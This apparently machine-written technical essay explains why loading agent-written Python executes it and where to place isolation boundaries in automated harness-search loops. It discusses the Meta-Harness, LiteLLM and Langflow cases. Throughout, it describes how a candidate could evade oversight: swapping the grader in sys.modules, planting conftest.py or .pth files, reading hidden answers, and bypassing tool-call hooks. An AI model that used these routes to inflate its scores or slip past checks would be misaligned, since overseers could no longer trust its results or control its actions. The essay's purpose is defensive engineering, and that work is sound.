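# Isolating agent-written Python code: why loading a module runs it, and where to put the boundary

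## Agents that write the code of other agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step. The model replies to a prompt, and the surrounding software acts on the reply and builds the next prompt. That software is ordinary code, often Python, and several research groups now have a second agent write it. The second agent writes successive versions, and a separate program runs each one on test tasks and grades it.

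Grading a program means running it, usually before any person has read it. Isolation means running such code where it can reach only the files, servers and other programs that its job requires. Loading a Python file executes it, so a new version of an agent can read or delete files before it sends any request to a language model, and before any check on those requests runs.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and defines an agent as a model plus a harness, the software around the model that builds the prompts, runs the tools and handles the replies. The smallest harness in the comparison, mini-SWE-agent, takes roughly 100 lines of Python, while commercial harnesses reach a million lines.

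A tool is a function that the model can ask the harness to run, for example one that executes a shell command. The model makes the request by producing text with the tool's name and arguments. A hook is a function that the harness calls at a fixed point, such as just before a tool runs, to log, change or refuse the action. The model does not choose whether a hook runs. Anthropic, in the documentation of its coding agent Claude Code, describes hooks as handlers that "execute automatically at specific points" in the program's lifecycle.

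Benchmark designers also use "harness" for the program that runs a finished agent on test tasks. Barbaste and colleagues describe this as the same word with the wrapping in the opposite direction. "Scorer" is a less ambiguous name for that program.

### One iteration of Meta-Harness

Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, keep the language model fixed and search for a better harness. In one of their three experiments the model classifies texts. It might have to pick, out of 215 criminal charges, the one that fits a description of a case, and the harness decides which earlier cases, with their correct answers, go into the prompt. The agent that writes new harnesses is the proposer, in their experiments Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model. A candidate is a new version that the proposer has written and the search has not yet accepted. Each candidate in Meta-Harness is a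 single-file Python program, and a typical run evaluates about 60 of them over 20 iterations. One iteration goes like this:

1. Propose. The proposer has a directory with the source code, scores and execution traces of all earlier candidates, and it searches this directory with ordinary terminal commands. In a run on TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 tasks at the command line, it read a median of 82 files per iteration. It then forms a guess about why earlier candidates failed and writes one or more new ones.
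2. Validate the interface. The scorer will call certain methods of the candidate by name (in the text-classification example, `predict` and `learn_from_batch` among others), so the loop first checks that the candidate has them and that they work. A candidate that fails goes no further.
3. Evaluate. The scorer runs the candidate, now with the language model behind it, on the search set, which is the group of tasks set aside for this purpose.
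4. Log. The code, the traces and the scores go into a new directory, where the proposer finds them in the next round.

After the last iteration, a final evaluation scores the best candidates on a test set whose results the proposer has never seen. In text classification, the winner reached 48.6% average accuracy on the test sets, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed harness. Lee and colleagues report that a run takes a few hours and that a discovered harness has roughly 100 to 1,000 lines. If all 60 candidates are about that long, a run produces 6,000 to 60,000 lines of new Python in that time, more than anyone will review by hand before it runs.

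The validation step doesn't protect against harmful code, because it runs the candidate being tested. In Appendix D, a list of engineering tips, Lee and colleagues recommend a small test that "imports the module, instantiates the class, and calls both methods" on a handful of examples. This is sound engineering advice, because such a test catches most broken candidates in seconds. They write that it keeps the cost of failures near zero, but they are counting only wasted evaluations, not damage done by the code. The import executes the statements at the top level of the file, creating an instance executes the constructor, and the method calls execute the rest. If a candidate deletes a directory during import and then raises an error, it fails validation, but the directory has already been deleted.

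In the code that the group released, candidates run even earlier than the algorithm suggests. In the text-classification example, the proposer follows an instruction file, Stanford IRIS Lab's *Meta-harness meta-harness*, under which it imports each candidate with a one-line Python command as soon as it has written the file. According to *Meta-Harness*, a review of the repository in the knowledge base Commonplace, the main program then imports the candidate again. For TerminalBench-2, the main program also tries the candidate on one small task. The candidate has therefore executed at least twice before the benchmark itself begins.

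Other groups have built similar loops. *HarnessFlow* (2026), which uses Meta-Harness as a comparison method, counts a candidate as valid only if it passes a runtime compatibility check and its evaluation yields a score. In *MoMHa*, Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026) run each candidate against a mock language model before the real evaluation, so a whole round of execution takes place without any real model calls. The candidates differ in form more than the loops do. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* (2026), the candidate is a Python class that overrides parts of a simple starting agent. In *Meta-RTL* (2026), which is about optimizing chip designs, it is a complete Python package.

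### What a candidate can reach

How much harm a running candidate can do depends on what the operating system allows. A process is a running program together with its own area of memory, and it runs under a user account, usually that of the person who started it. To open a file, contact a server or start another program, a process has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks whether the process has permission, then either carries out the request or returns an error. That check depends on the process and its account, not on which line of Python led to the request or who wrote the line. Security engineers use the term ambient authority for access that code has merely because of the process and account it runs under. A candidate that runs with no further precautions has all of this access.

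The one-line import command mentioned above starts a new Python process, so a crash there leaves the main program running. But the new process runs under the same account and, by default, inherits the environment variables of the process that launched it. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in those variables.

The program that manages the search is the host process. It holds, or sits next to, a good deal that a candidate could read or damage:

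- Credentials, above all the key that pays for model calls. The candidate needs the model in order to work at all. In the TerminalBench-2 example it calls the model's interface directly through a software library, so unless something stands in between, the key has to be available to the candidate's own process.
- Hidden test data. The text-classification example stores test results in a separate directory, away from the records that the proposer studies. A separate directory is no obstacle to a program under the same account.
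- The scorer. A candidate could edit its code on disk. If the two share a process, the candidate could also replace the grading function in memory with a single assignment, and that takes no system call at all.
- Other candidates, with their scores and traces. Since the proposer learns from these records, one false entry could misdirect every later iteration.
- The user's files, meaning everything else that the account can open.

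*AgentDiscover* (2026), a system in which agents search for solutions to scientific and engineering problems, lists similar safeguards. Its server never places the evaluator or the database password inside an agent's container. Before any candidate solution exists, the server fetches the hidden evaluation data into a cache that no agent can see.

Meta-Harness relies more on written instructions. Stanford IRIS Lab's *Meta-harness meta-harness-terminal-bench-2*, the instruction file for the other example, states that "The search space is arbitrary Python code" and invites the proposer to call any library and rewrite any method. It also forbids the proposer to modify existing agents or the main program. That rule may well influence what the proposer writes, but it doesn't restrict what the candidate can do once it runs, because the kernel enforces file permissions, not the rules in the instruction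 file.

### Two harms and two kinds of code

The more obvious harm is damage to the host, such as stolen keys, deleted files or a bill for unwanted model calls. A candidate can also corrupt the score by getting a higher grade without being any better at the task. This can happen without any damage to the host, as when a candidate reads the hidden answers and makes the experiment worthless. A candidate that deletes the user's photographs, on the other hand, may still have a valid score.

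Researchers who build these systems often focus first on protecting the score. *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop, designed in response to contaminated evaluations and unlimited spending. The system restricts the proposer's access to held-out test data and blocks changes to the evaluation code. It also prevents the proposer from switching the agent to a stronger language model, which would raise the score without improving the harness. *Meta-RTL* likewise keeps the evaluator out of reach of both the proposer and the candidate, so that any gain must come from a better search procedure.

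Isolating a running candidate does not prevent it from inflating its score with answers already in its source code. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization*, the proposer can read reference fixes for the tasks in its search set, and a candidate can replace the patch that the agent submits. A proposer could therefore copy the fixes into a candidate, which would submit them in place of the agent's patches. Testing the candidate on new tasks would expose this. Lee and colleagues had no new tasks for TerminalBench-2, because the search and the final evaluation use the same 89 tasks, so they inspected the harnesses by hand and searched them automatically for text specific to particular tasks.

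Agent-written code can be mistaken or hostile. Mistaken code does harm unintentionally. The first two candidates in the TerminalBench-2 run came with a new prompt that encouraged the agent to clean up, and the pass rate fell from 64.4% to 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer later concluded that agents had deleted things their tasks still needed. That happened inside the task environment, but a careless cleanup command in the candidate's own Python could delete needed files on the host. Hostile code is meant to do harm. It might come from a proposer that pursues a high score by any available route, from instructions that an outsider planted in material the proposer reads, or from a library that the candidate imports. A barrier that is good enough for mistakes can be useless against an attack, because mistaken code usually stops with an error when an operation is blocked, whereas hostile code may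 try other routes.

People propose four places to stop a candidate. A hook inside the agent can examine each tool call and refuse it before the harness carries it out. At the language level, a program can reject dangerous source code or remove parts of Python. Mukherjee and Tanjim, for example, parse each candidate and reject those that import modules for file or network access. The operating system can confine a separate process, such as the worker in *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), which has no credentials or network access and cannot start further processes. Finally, the candidate can run in a container, a group of processes with their own view of files and network, or in a virtual machine with its own kernel. *AgentDiscover* copies each solution into a separate container for evaluation and, on most of its backends, cuts off network access there.

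## What Python executes when it loads a module

Importing a candidate executes its file, because functions and classes don't exist until Python executes the statements that define them. A scorer that needs a candidate's `predict` method therefore has to run the whole file, even if it imports only one name. *PEP 810* (Galindo Salgado, Méndez Bravo and colleagues, 2025), a proposal to change the language, points out that Python always executes the complete file because it has no way to execute only part of one.

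A module is the object in memory that an import produces, and it usually corresponds to one `.py` file. A package is a module that can contain other modules, and it is usually a directory of files. Load time is when Python imports a module and executes its top-level statements, before the host calls any of its functions.

### From a name to running code

*The import system*, a chapter of the Python documentation, sets out the sequence. For a plain statement such as `import weather_tool`, it goes like this:

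1. Look in the cache. Python keeps a dictionary called `sys.modules` with every module that the current process has already imported. If the name is there, the import ends and no code runs.
2. Import the parents. If the name has dots in it, as in `agents.tools.weather`, Python first imports `agents` and then `agents.tools`. An ordinary package has a file called `__init__.py`, which can contain any code at all, and Python executes it at this point.
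3. Find the file. Python goes through a list of finders, objects that each know one kind of place to look. By default there are three, for modules built into the interpreter, for modules frozen into it in compiled form, and for files along a search path. A finder that recognises the name returns a description of the module, called a spec, and does not load anything.
4. Create an empty module object and fill in its basic attributes, such as its name and where it came from.
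5. Enter the object in `sys.modules`. This happens before any of the module's code runs, because that code may import the same module again, directly or through another file. Without the entry, the import could go round in circles.
6. Execute the code. Python calls a method named `exec_module` on the loader, the object responsible for this kind of file. The loader runs the module's code, and the functions, classes and variables that the code creates become the contents of the module.
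7. Hand over the result. Python takes whatever `sys.modules` now holds under the name, and the `import` statement assigns it to a variable.

The candidate controls the process during step 6 and can change what other code receives when it imports a module, because `sys.modules` is an ordinary writable dictionary. A module can replace its own entry while it runs, and the host then receives the replacement instead of the object Python created in step 4. It can also replace other entries, so the next part of the program that imports the grading module, for example, gets a substitute.

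If a module's code raises an exception, Python removes the module from the cache and passes the exception to the code that requested the import, so a second attempt executes the file again from the top. Other modules that the candidate successfully imported stay in the cache. A host that loads candidates in its own process must also catch `SystemExit`, which a candidate raises if it calls `sys.exit()` at the top level. The usual `except Exception` does not catch it, so one such call can end the whole search.

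Host programs seldom use the `import` statement for candidates, because they don't know the file names in advance. Many call `importlib.import_module`, which takes the name as a string and goes through the same steps. Others load a file directly by its path, which skips the search and the cache but still calls `exec_module`.

Step 6 has three stages for a module that comes as source code. Python parses the text into a syntax tree, a structured representation of the statements. It then compiles the tree into bytecode, the simpler instructions that the interpreter carries out. Finally, it executes the bytecode, which is the only stage that runs the candidate. A program can therefore parse and compile a candidate to screen it without running any of it, although an enormous or deeply nested file can still exhaust memory or crash the interpreter during either stage.

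Python compiles the whole file before it executes the first statement, so a missing bracket on the last line prevents any of the file from running. If the last line instead contains a misspelled variable, Python raises an error only when it reaches that line, after running everything above it. A report that the candidate failed to load could therefore mean that none of its code ran or that nearly all of it did.

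To save time, Python stores the bytecode in a `.pyc` file and reuses it on the next import. According to the Python documentation, it skips compilation by default if the source file's modification time and size match those recorded in the `.pyc` file. If a proposer writes two versions of the same length within the same second, Python may therefore run the older one. Python also supports a kind of `.pyc` file that it loads without this check. Anyone who can write `.pyc` files can make Python execute something other than the source that a reviewer read.

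### What runs and what waits

The dividing line is simple for plain statements and less obvious for definitions.

| Part of the file | At load time | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level statement, including `if`, loops and `try` | Runs, in order | |
| `import` | Loads that module and everything it imports in turn | |
| Function definition | Decorators and default arguments run | The body runs at each call |
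| Class definition | The class body runs, then any metaclass or subclass hook | The body of a method runs at each call |
| Type annotation on a function | Runs, up to Python 3.13 | From Python 3.14, runs when some code reads it |
| Block under `if __name__ == "__main__":` | Only the comparison runs | The block runs if someone starts the file as a script |

A decorator is a function that receives another function and returns it, possibly changed. Programmers write it with an `@` sign on the line above a definition. Agent frameworks use decorators to mark which functions the model may call as tools. A default argument is the value a parameter takes if the caller doesn't supply one. Python computes it once, when it executes the definition, so any function call in the default runs at load time.

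The body of a class is a block of ordinary statements, which Python runs from top to bottom as soon as it reaches the class definition. Python then creates the class by calling its metaclass, the object that builds classes, which a programmer can customize. If the class inherits from another one, Python also calls the parent's `__init_subclass__` method. Loading the class-based candidates in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents via Harness-Policy Optimization* therefore runs their class bodies, even if nobody creates an instance.

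Legitimate code often uses these features. Galindo Salgado and colleagues describe a widespread pattern in which modules add themselves to a central registry as a side effect of import, often with decorators and sometimes with metaclasses or `__init_subclass__`. Banning all load-time activity would therefore break much legitimate software, including many tool modules.

Python 3.14 delays running annotations until something reads them, but this has a limited effect on agents. Frameworks often use annotations to work out which arguments a tool takes, so that they can tell the model. If a framework's decorator reads the annotations, they still run at load time.

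One `import` line can also run far more code than the candidate contains. In a speed test, Galindo Salgado and colleagues imported all 278 importable top-level modules of Python's standard library. Python loaded 392 modules, because those modules imported others. Third-party libraries also import other modules, so a 100-line candidate that begins by importing a large library may execute tens of thousands of lines before reaching its second statement.

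Loading a module can also cause code to run after the import finishes. A top-level statement can start a thread, a second line of execution within the same process, which keeps running after the host has loaded the module. A top-level statement can also register a function for Python to call when the process exits.

### A tool module of twelve lines

The following file, `weather_tool.py`, defines one tool that a model could call. It prints a line wherever something runs.

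```python
print("top of the file")

def default_city():
    print("default argument")
    return "Oslo"

def tool(function):
    print("decorator on", function.__name__)
    return function

@tool
def weather(city=default_city()):
    print("function body")
    return "rain in " + city

print("end of the file")
```

Suppose that a harness imports this file, sends a question about umbrellas to a language model, and gets a reply that asks for the `weather` tool with no arguments. The harness then calls the function. The output is:

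```text
top of the file
default argument
decorator on weather
end of the file
      <-- the import is over; the first model call comes here
function body
```

Four of the five lines appear before the harness contacts the model. The two `def` statements at the start print nothing, because they only create functions. When Python reaches the definition of `weather`, it calls `default_city` to get the value of the default argument. Then it creates the function object and passes it to `tool`. The body of `weather` doesn't run until the harness calls the function. On a second call, only "function body" appears again, because Python computed the default once and kept it.

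Each `print` here stands in for anything the process can do. The line in `default_city` could read an environment variable or open a network connection, and someone skimming the file would find it inside the definition of a tool that nobody has called. A hook that examines tool calls runs just before "function body" is printed, when the other four prints have already run.

### Langflow: validation that executed code

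Langflow is an open-source program for assembling AI agents and workflows from ready-made components. Users can also write components in Python, and the Langflow server has an address, `/api/v1/validate/code`, for checking that code. In versions before 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server over the network could execute arbitrary code on it by sending a request to this address, without logging in. The vulnerability database OSV rates the flaw, *CVE-2025-3248*, 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

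GCVE (2025), another vulnerability database, published its record of the flaw on 7 April 2025 and credits Naveen Sunkavally of the security company Horizon3.ai with the discovery. The record lists the flaw as actively exploited and the attack as automatable. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, also includes the flaw in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities.

The Python-specific advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2025-36* (2025), links to a Horizon3.ai write-up about the abuse of Python's `exec` function, which executes whatever source text a program passes to it. A validator might use `exec` to catch errors that parsing misses, such as a default argument that refers to a variable that doesn't exist. It might execute only the function definitions, to avoid running the function bodies. This would still run the decorators and default arguments, as in the weather example.

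The databases classify the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function. That fits a public server, where the obvious fix is to require a login. A login would not help a system like Meta-Harness, where the proposer is authorised to write code and the validator runs every candidate by design. The risk there depends on what the validator can access while it runs a candidate, whoever submitted it.

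### Loading a second version

A search loop may load many versions of the same file, but Python caches modules by name. If the host imports `candidate`, the proposer rewrites `candidate.py`, and the host imports `candidate` again in the same process, Python finds the name in `sys.modules` and returns the old version. The host would then score the previous candidate and record the result under the new one. Python can also miss newly created files, because finders may cache directory contents. According to Python's `importlib` documentation, programs that create modules while running should call `invalidate_caches()`.

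`importlib.reload` loads a module again by executing its file from the top, so reloading `weather_tool` prints the first four lines a second time. However, it reuses the existing module object, so names that the old version defined and the new version doesn't are still there after the reload. This can make a comparison between the two versions unfair. If version 1 defines a helper function `clean` and version 2 calls `clean` without defining it, version 2 works after a reload but would crash in a new process.

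Other parts of the program may also keep references to parts of the old version. If the scorer earlier ran `from candidate import predict`, its `predict` is still the old function. Objects created from an old class keep the old methods. According to the Python documentation, a module stays in `sys.modules` after a failed reload, unlike after a failed first import. If the new version failed halfway through, the module may contain a mixture of both versions.

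A host can delete the entry from the cache and import the name again, which creates a new module object. This removes the leftover names but does not undo changes the old candidate made elsewhere in the process, such as replacing a function in a shared library. Starting a new Python process for each candidate clears all of this state, and is worth doing for accurate scores even if every candidate is harmless.

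### Lazy imports postpone execution

Python 3.15 introduces a way to delay an import until the program needs it. When a programmer writes `lazy import weather_tool`, Python creates a placeholder and loads the module the first time the program uses the name. The documentation page *What's new in Python 3.15* gives the release date as 9 October 2026. The Python Steering Council, which decides on changes to the language, approved the proposal unanimously in its *PEP 810* decision, and the proposal is now final.

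The purpose is speed. Many command-line programs load dozens of modules just to print their help text, and Galindo Salgado and colleagues report that lazy imports can cut start-up time by 50 to 70%. They don't present the feature as a security measure, and they summarise its effect by writing that lazy imports "only change when something happens, not what happens". If the harness in the weather example used a lazy import and first touched the module when the model asked for the tool, the output would be:

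```text
      <-- the lazy import prints nothing; the first model call comes here
top of the file
default argument
decorator on weather
end of the file
function body
```

All five lines are still there. This arrangement would probably not work in a real agent, because a decorator that registers tools wouldn't have run by the time the harness sent the model its list of tools. Galindo Salgado and colleagues warn about this kind of module and recommend an explicit function that registers everything.

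The new `lazy` keyword does not affect `importlib.import_module`, the usual way of loading candidates, which still executes the module at once. Lazy imports are available only at the top level of a file, outside `try` blocks, and not for the form `from module import *`. An interpreter-wide switch can make all eligible imports lazy. The proposal defines a second setting, `none`, that makes all imports immediate, including those marked `lazy`, but *What's new in Python 3.15* does not list it. Neither setting can contain a hostile candidate, because the candidate can change the mode from inside the process with `sys.set_lazy_imports()`.

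Lazy imports make it harder for someone testing candidates to predict when imported code will run. A candidate can import a library lazily and use it in only one branch of one method. If the smoke test during validation never takes that branch, the library runs for the first time during scoring. If the library then fails to load, Python tries again at the next use, rerunning the statements above the error each time.

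Lazy imports in the host are a more serious risk, because Python looks for a lazily imported module when it is first used, with the search path as it stands then. Galindo Salgado and colleagues advise programs that install packages into their own environment to finish their imports beforehand, because a newly installed package could replace the module the program meant to load. A search program that shares an environment with its candidates faces the same risk. If the host postpones an import until after a candidate has run, the candidate may have put a different file where Python will look for the module.

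### Start-up files

Some Python code runs without an import statement in any program. When the interpreter starts, it normally loads a standard module called `site`, which prepares the search path. The documentation of that module, *site* in the Python documentation, describes several ways for it to run further code before the first line of the user's program:

- Files ending in `.pth`, in the `site-packages` directory where installed libraries live. Their main job is to list additional directories for the search path. But if a line begins with `import`, Python executes the entire line, and a programmer can fit several statements on it with semicolons.
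- Files ending in `.start`, new in Python 3.15, which name functions for Python to call.
- A module named `sitecustomize`, which administrators use to configure an installation. Python imports it if it exists.
- A module named `usercustomize`, the equivalent for a single user.

This code runs whether or not the program uses the package that installed it. It runs before the harness starts, so none of the harness's hooks can apply. A reviewer reading the candidate's source wouldn't find it either, because the candidate need not mention the package.

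Python reads `.pth` files from a directory inside the user's home directory as well as from the central one. A candidate that runs under the user's own account can ordinarily write to the user's directory. A file left there in one iteration could run inside the scorer or the host process the next time either starts, even if the candidate's own process ended long before. A virtual environment, a separate set of installed packages for one project, ignores the user's directory unless its configuration includes the system's packages. This prevents the problem only if the candidate can't write to the host's virtual environment instead.

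Python's `-S` switch turns off the automatic work of `site`. It also removes `site-packages` from the search path, so a harness that depends on installed libraries would need another way to find them. The narrower `-s` switch leaves out only the user's `site-packages` directory.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, describes two altered versions that attackers published in March 2026 on PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages. In both versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, a module of the library's proxy server contained malicious code that ran when a program imported the module. Version 1.82.8 also had a file called `litellm_init.pth`, which collected environment variables, access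 keys for remote servers and credentials for cloud services.

The two versions were one release apart but had different triggers. In a note the same day, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that version 1.82.7 took effect only if somebody imported the affected file, whereas installing 1.82.8 was enough. More exactly, the `.pth` file in 1.82.8 ran the next time any Python interpreter started and read the directory containing it, even if the interpreter was running an unrelated script.

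According to the maintainers' account, *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), version 1.82.7 was uploaded at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the problem to PyPI, gives 10:52 for version 1.82.8. Dholakia and Jaff write that the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, and that they were deleted by 16:00. Willison's note says "just a few hours", but the maintainers' figure is more recent and more specific, so it is probably more accurate. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March, along with a release process that uses isolated environments.

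A person who updates a library once a month would probably have missed the altered package in those forty minutes. But an automated search running at the pace of Meta-Harness could have installed it several times if it built a fresh environment for each candidate with the newest version of every library. Fixing the exact version of each library, with a checksum to confirm the contents, would have prevented this. So the code to isolate includes the libraries that a candidate brings with it, even if the proposer is trustworthy and the candidate's own code is safe.

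In a search system, exposing the environment variables would do the most damage, because a `.pth` file can read the key for model calls from them before the harness has loaded any code.

### What Python 3.15 changes about start-up code

A week after the LiteLLM compromise, the long-time Python developer Barry Warsaw opened a proposal to reform `.pth` files. An April draft of *PEP 829* (Warsaw, 2026) mentions recent attacks that used them. Warsaw objects that these files run code as a side effect of how Python processes lines that begin with `import`, and that this was never a proper feature. He adds that the code is written as a string, which both people and scanning tools find hard to examine.

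Warsaw's replacement is the `.start` file, in which each line names a module and a function in it, in the form `package.module:function`. Python first applies the directory lists from all `.pth` files, then imports each named module and calls the function with no arguments. An administrator can see from the file names which packages run code at start-up, and can look up the functions in ordinary source files. Warsaw also points out that audit hooks, which are functions the interpreter calls when events such as imports occur, can monitor this process.

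Python 3.15 still executes `import` lines in `.pth` files unless a `.start` file with the same base name exists, and it mentions the deprecation only if the user asks for detailed output. According to the *site* documentation, versions 3.18 and 3.19 will silently ignore the lines, and version 3.20 will issue a warning. Python has one major release a year, so the lines will stop working in 2029, and only for users who have upgraded to 3.18 or later.

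This would not have stopped the LiteLLM attack in Python 3.15, where `litellm_init.pth` would run just as before. In 3.18 that file would do nothing, but the attackers could ship a `.start` file instead. Warsaw writes that his proposal doesn't eliminate the attack surface. In its *PEP 829* decision, the Python Steering Council asked him to acknowledge explicitly that the threat of a malicious package running code at start-up is unchanged, and said the benefit is being able to inspect what a package is set to run. That helps people who investigate incidents or screen packages before installing them, but it doesn't limit what the code can do once it runs.

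### Installation and test collection

Installing a package can also run its code. The standard installer, pip, unpacks a wheel, which is an archive of finished files, without running anything from the package. A source distribution has to be built first, and the build executes code that the package supplies, traditionally a script called `setup.py`. Sometimes pip has to run part of the build just to find a package's dependencies. If a loop installed a packaged candidate, like those in Meta-RTL, from its source directory, it would run the candidate's build script before importing the candidate.

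The pip option `--only-binary :all:` blocks source distributions, which can run code during installation. This is a useful precaution, but a wheel can contain a `.pth` file with code that runs the next time Python starts.

Tests are the last case, and they directly affect scores. The test runner pytest finds tests by importing the test files, which executes their top-level statements before any test runs. It also imports files named `conftest.py`, which hold shared setup code, even if no test mentions them. pytest performs these imports even with the option `--collect-only`, which lists the tests without running them.

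Benchmarks for coding agents often apply the agent's changes to a software project and then run the project's tests. If those changes can include a `conftest.py`, the agent's code runs in the same process as the tests and can alter the results that pytest reports. The scorer can restore the original test files and delete any new `conftest.py`, but the tests still import the code the agent changed into that process. For a trustworthy grade, the scorer has to record the result somewhere that process can't write.

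## Hooks and permission checks inside the agent

An agent's action is easiest to check when the model requests it, because the request already has a tool name and arguments and the harness has to process it anyway. Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent Codex both offer hooks for this. Claude Code also has permission rules that determine whether it allows a tool call, refuses it or asks the user. These checks work well on actions the model requests, but badly on a candidate's own Python, which can act without making a tool call.

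### From the model's reply to the tool

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* walks through a hook that stops a destructive shell command:

1. Registration. The user adds an entry to a settings file. It names an event (`PreToolUse`, which occurs before each tool call), a tool (`Bash`, which runs shell commands) and a script. An optional filter limits the entry to commands that begin with `rm`, the command for deleting files.
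2. Model reply. The model asks for the Bash tool with the argument `rm -rf /tmp/build`. So far this is only text.
3. Matching. Claude Code compares the request with the registered entries. If the tool or the command doesn't match, it skips the script.
4. Decision. Claude Code starts the script and passes it the tool's name and arguments, along with details such as the working directory. The script finds `rm -rf` in the command and prints a refusal with a reason.
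5. Refusal or execution. Claude Code drops the call and shows the model the reason, so the model can try something else. If the script had printed nothing, the call would have gone on to the permission system, which could still have refused it.

Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK can register a function in their program. In Anthropic's example, the function refuses any change to a file named `.env`, where developers often keep passwords. Either way, the check belongs to the code that handles tool requests. A minimal version of that code looks like this:

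```python
def run_tool(name, arguments):
    if before_tool(name, arguments) == "deny":
        return "The hook refused this call."
    return tools[name](**arguments)
```

The `before_tool` hook runs only when `run_tool` calls it. If code elsewhere in the program deletes a file directly, the hook doesn't run because that code never calls `run_tool`.

### The case for hooks

The best argument for hooks is that they can allow or refuse an action based on what it means. When an agent sends an email, the kernel gets a request to write encrypted bytes to a network connection. It can allow or refuse the connection, but it can't distinguish a reply to a colleague from a message that forwards the whole mailbox to a stranger. A hook on the email tool receives the recipient and the text. Similarly, if a company wants to let its agent issue refunds of up to 50 euros, a hook can enforce that limit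 in one line, whereas the operating system can't identify a refund.

A hook can also involve a person. In Claude Code, it can allow a call, refuse it, change its arguments or have the program prompt the user for a decision. When the kernel blocks an operation, it usually returns only an error code, and the agent has to infer what was wrong.

Hooks are also more reliable than instructions. A model told never to touch the production database will probably comply, but Crosley, in *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, describes prompts as suggestions that are "usually followed, never guaranteed", while a hook runs every time. He adds that a hook's refusal holds even in the mode that bypasses permission prompts. This matters for an automated search, which may use that mode because nobody is there to answer the prompts. According to Anthropic, the same hooks also apply to subagents, which an agent starts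 to handle part of a task.

Hooks also make records and budgets uniform across different agents, as they do in VeRO. Ursekar and colleagues compare several coding agents as proposers, whose file-editing tools differ. VeRO attaches hooks to the tool layer, so any change to a file triggers a commit, a permanent snapshot in the version-control system Git. The researchers can then see what each proposer changed and when.

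All evaluations in VeRO go through one evaluator. The proposer names a commit and a set of test samples, and the evaluator checks out that commit, runs it, stores the results and subtracts one from the budget, which is eight evaluations per run in the main benchmark. Because the evaluator runs only committed versions, an edit that the hook fails to record can't affect a score until it is part of a commit.

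These hooks restrict the proposer. VeRO still has to execute the candidate to grade it, and a hook on the proposer's editing tool cannot control what the candidate does when it runs.

### What happens when a hook fails

Claude Code's hooks mostly fail open, which means a tool call goes ahead if its hook breaks. A script can block a call by exiting with code 2. If it exits with code 1, the usual failure code on Unix systems, and prints no valid decision, the call continues. Anthropic warns about this and about mistyped paths. If the settings file points to a script that doesn't exist, the check never runs, and the only sign is a notice in the transcript.

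A hook that takes too long has the same effect. By default, Claude Code waits ten minutes for a script, then cancels it and passes the call to the permission system. Since version 2.1.295, the `onFailure` setting can make Claude Code block the action instead.

Failing open makes sense for a hook that formats code, because a bug in the formatter shouldn't stop all work. It is a poor default for a security check in an unattended search, where nobody is likely to read the notice.

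Anthropic calls the filter on shell commands "best-effort", even though Claude Code checks each part of a compound command and runs the hook when it can't tell what a command will run. Anthropic recommends the permission system for firm rules, but that system also works on tool requests, so it too misses anything code does without making one.

### The reference-monitor conditions

In a 1972 study of computer security for the US Air Force, James P. Anderson described a standard for such checks. He called the component that decides every access by a program a reference monitor, and he set three conditions for it: the system must always invoke it, the programs it governs must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. Because loading a module runs its code, the first condition also requires the check to be in place before the module loads, which is easy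 to overlook.

By this standard, a hook works fairly well against a language model. The model only produces text, so it can act only if the harness carries out a request. If every request goes through `run_tool`, the hook covers everything the model does directly. The harness also starts before the model's first reply, so it can register the hook in time.

A Python module doesn't depend on the harness in this way. Suppose that `default_city` in the earlier weather example contained a careless cleanup command that deleted a directory. The hook would fail to stop it for several reasons:

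- Order. A hook that the harness attaches to the finished `weather` tool comes too late, because `default_city` runs while Python is still defining the tool. The harness could register a general hook for all tools before the import, but that doesn't help unless something calls it.
- Coverage. No model has requested a tool during the import, so `run_tool` never runs.
- Protection. The hook and the module share one process, and Python has no access control between modules. Code that runs during the import can change the functions that will later perform the check.
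- Size. The hook may be ten lines long, but to rely on it, a reviewer has to trust everything else in the process that could interfere with it. That includes the harness, the libraries and the candidate itself.

Even for tool calls, a short hook may not be able to determine what a command will do. If the call runs `python cleanup.py`, the hook receives only the script's name. To find out what the script deletes, the hook would have to read it and predict its behavior, which no ten-line function can do in general.

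Claude Code's hooks control its lifecycle and tool calls, but a hook on tool calls doesn't confine the Python code around the model. This limit isn't a defect in Claude Code.

### Where the check runs

In a harness search there are three places to put the check, and they differ a lot in strength.

| Where the check runs | In place before the candidate loads? | Covers load-time actions? | Protected from the candidate? | What people must verify |
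|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the candidate | No | No | No | Every new candidate |
| In a host that imports the candidate | Yes, if the host registers it first | No | No | Everything in the shared process |
| In a host that runs the candidate in another process | Yes | Only actions that need the host | Yes, if the candidate also can't change the host's files or memory | The code that handles requests, and the barrier between the processes |

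A hook inside the candidate is part of the code that the proposer rewrites, so it can disappear as a side effect of another change. For example, a proposer might replace the tool loop with a faster one and leave out the call to `before_tool`. If the score goes up, the search will keep the new version, so a safety check in the original agent may be gone a few iterations later.

A host that imports the candidate can keep the hook in its own source files, which at least prevents accidental deletion. It can register the hook before the import and give the candidate a `run_tool` function. If the candidate uses that function, the host gets a good log. But the candidate can also bypass the hook by calling Python's own file and network functions directly, at load time or later.

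If the candidate runs in a separate process, the host can check the messages between them. When only the host has the key for model calls, the candidate has to ask the host for each call, and the host can count the calls, look at the prompt and refuse when the budget runs out. This works whether the request comes from a top-level statement or a method, because the candidate can't make the call without the key.

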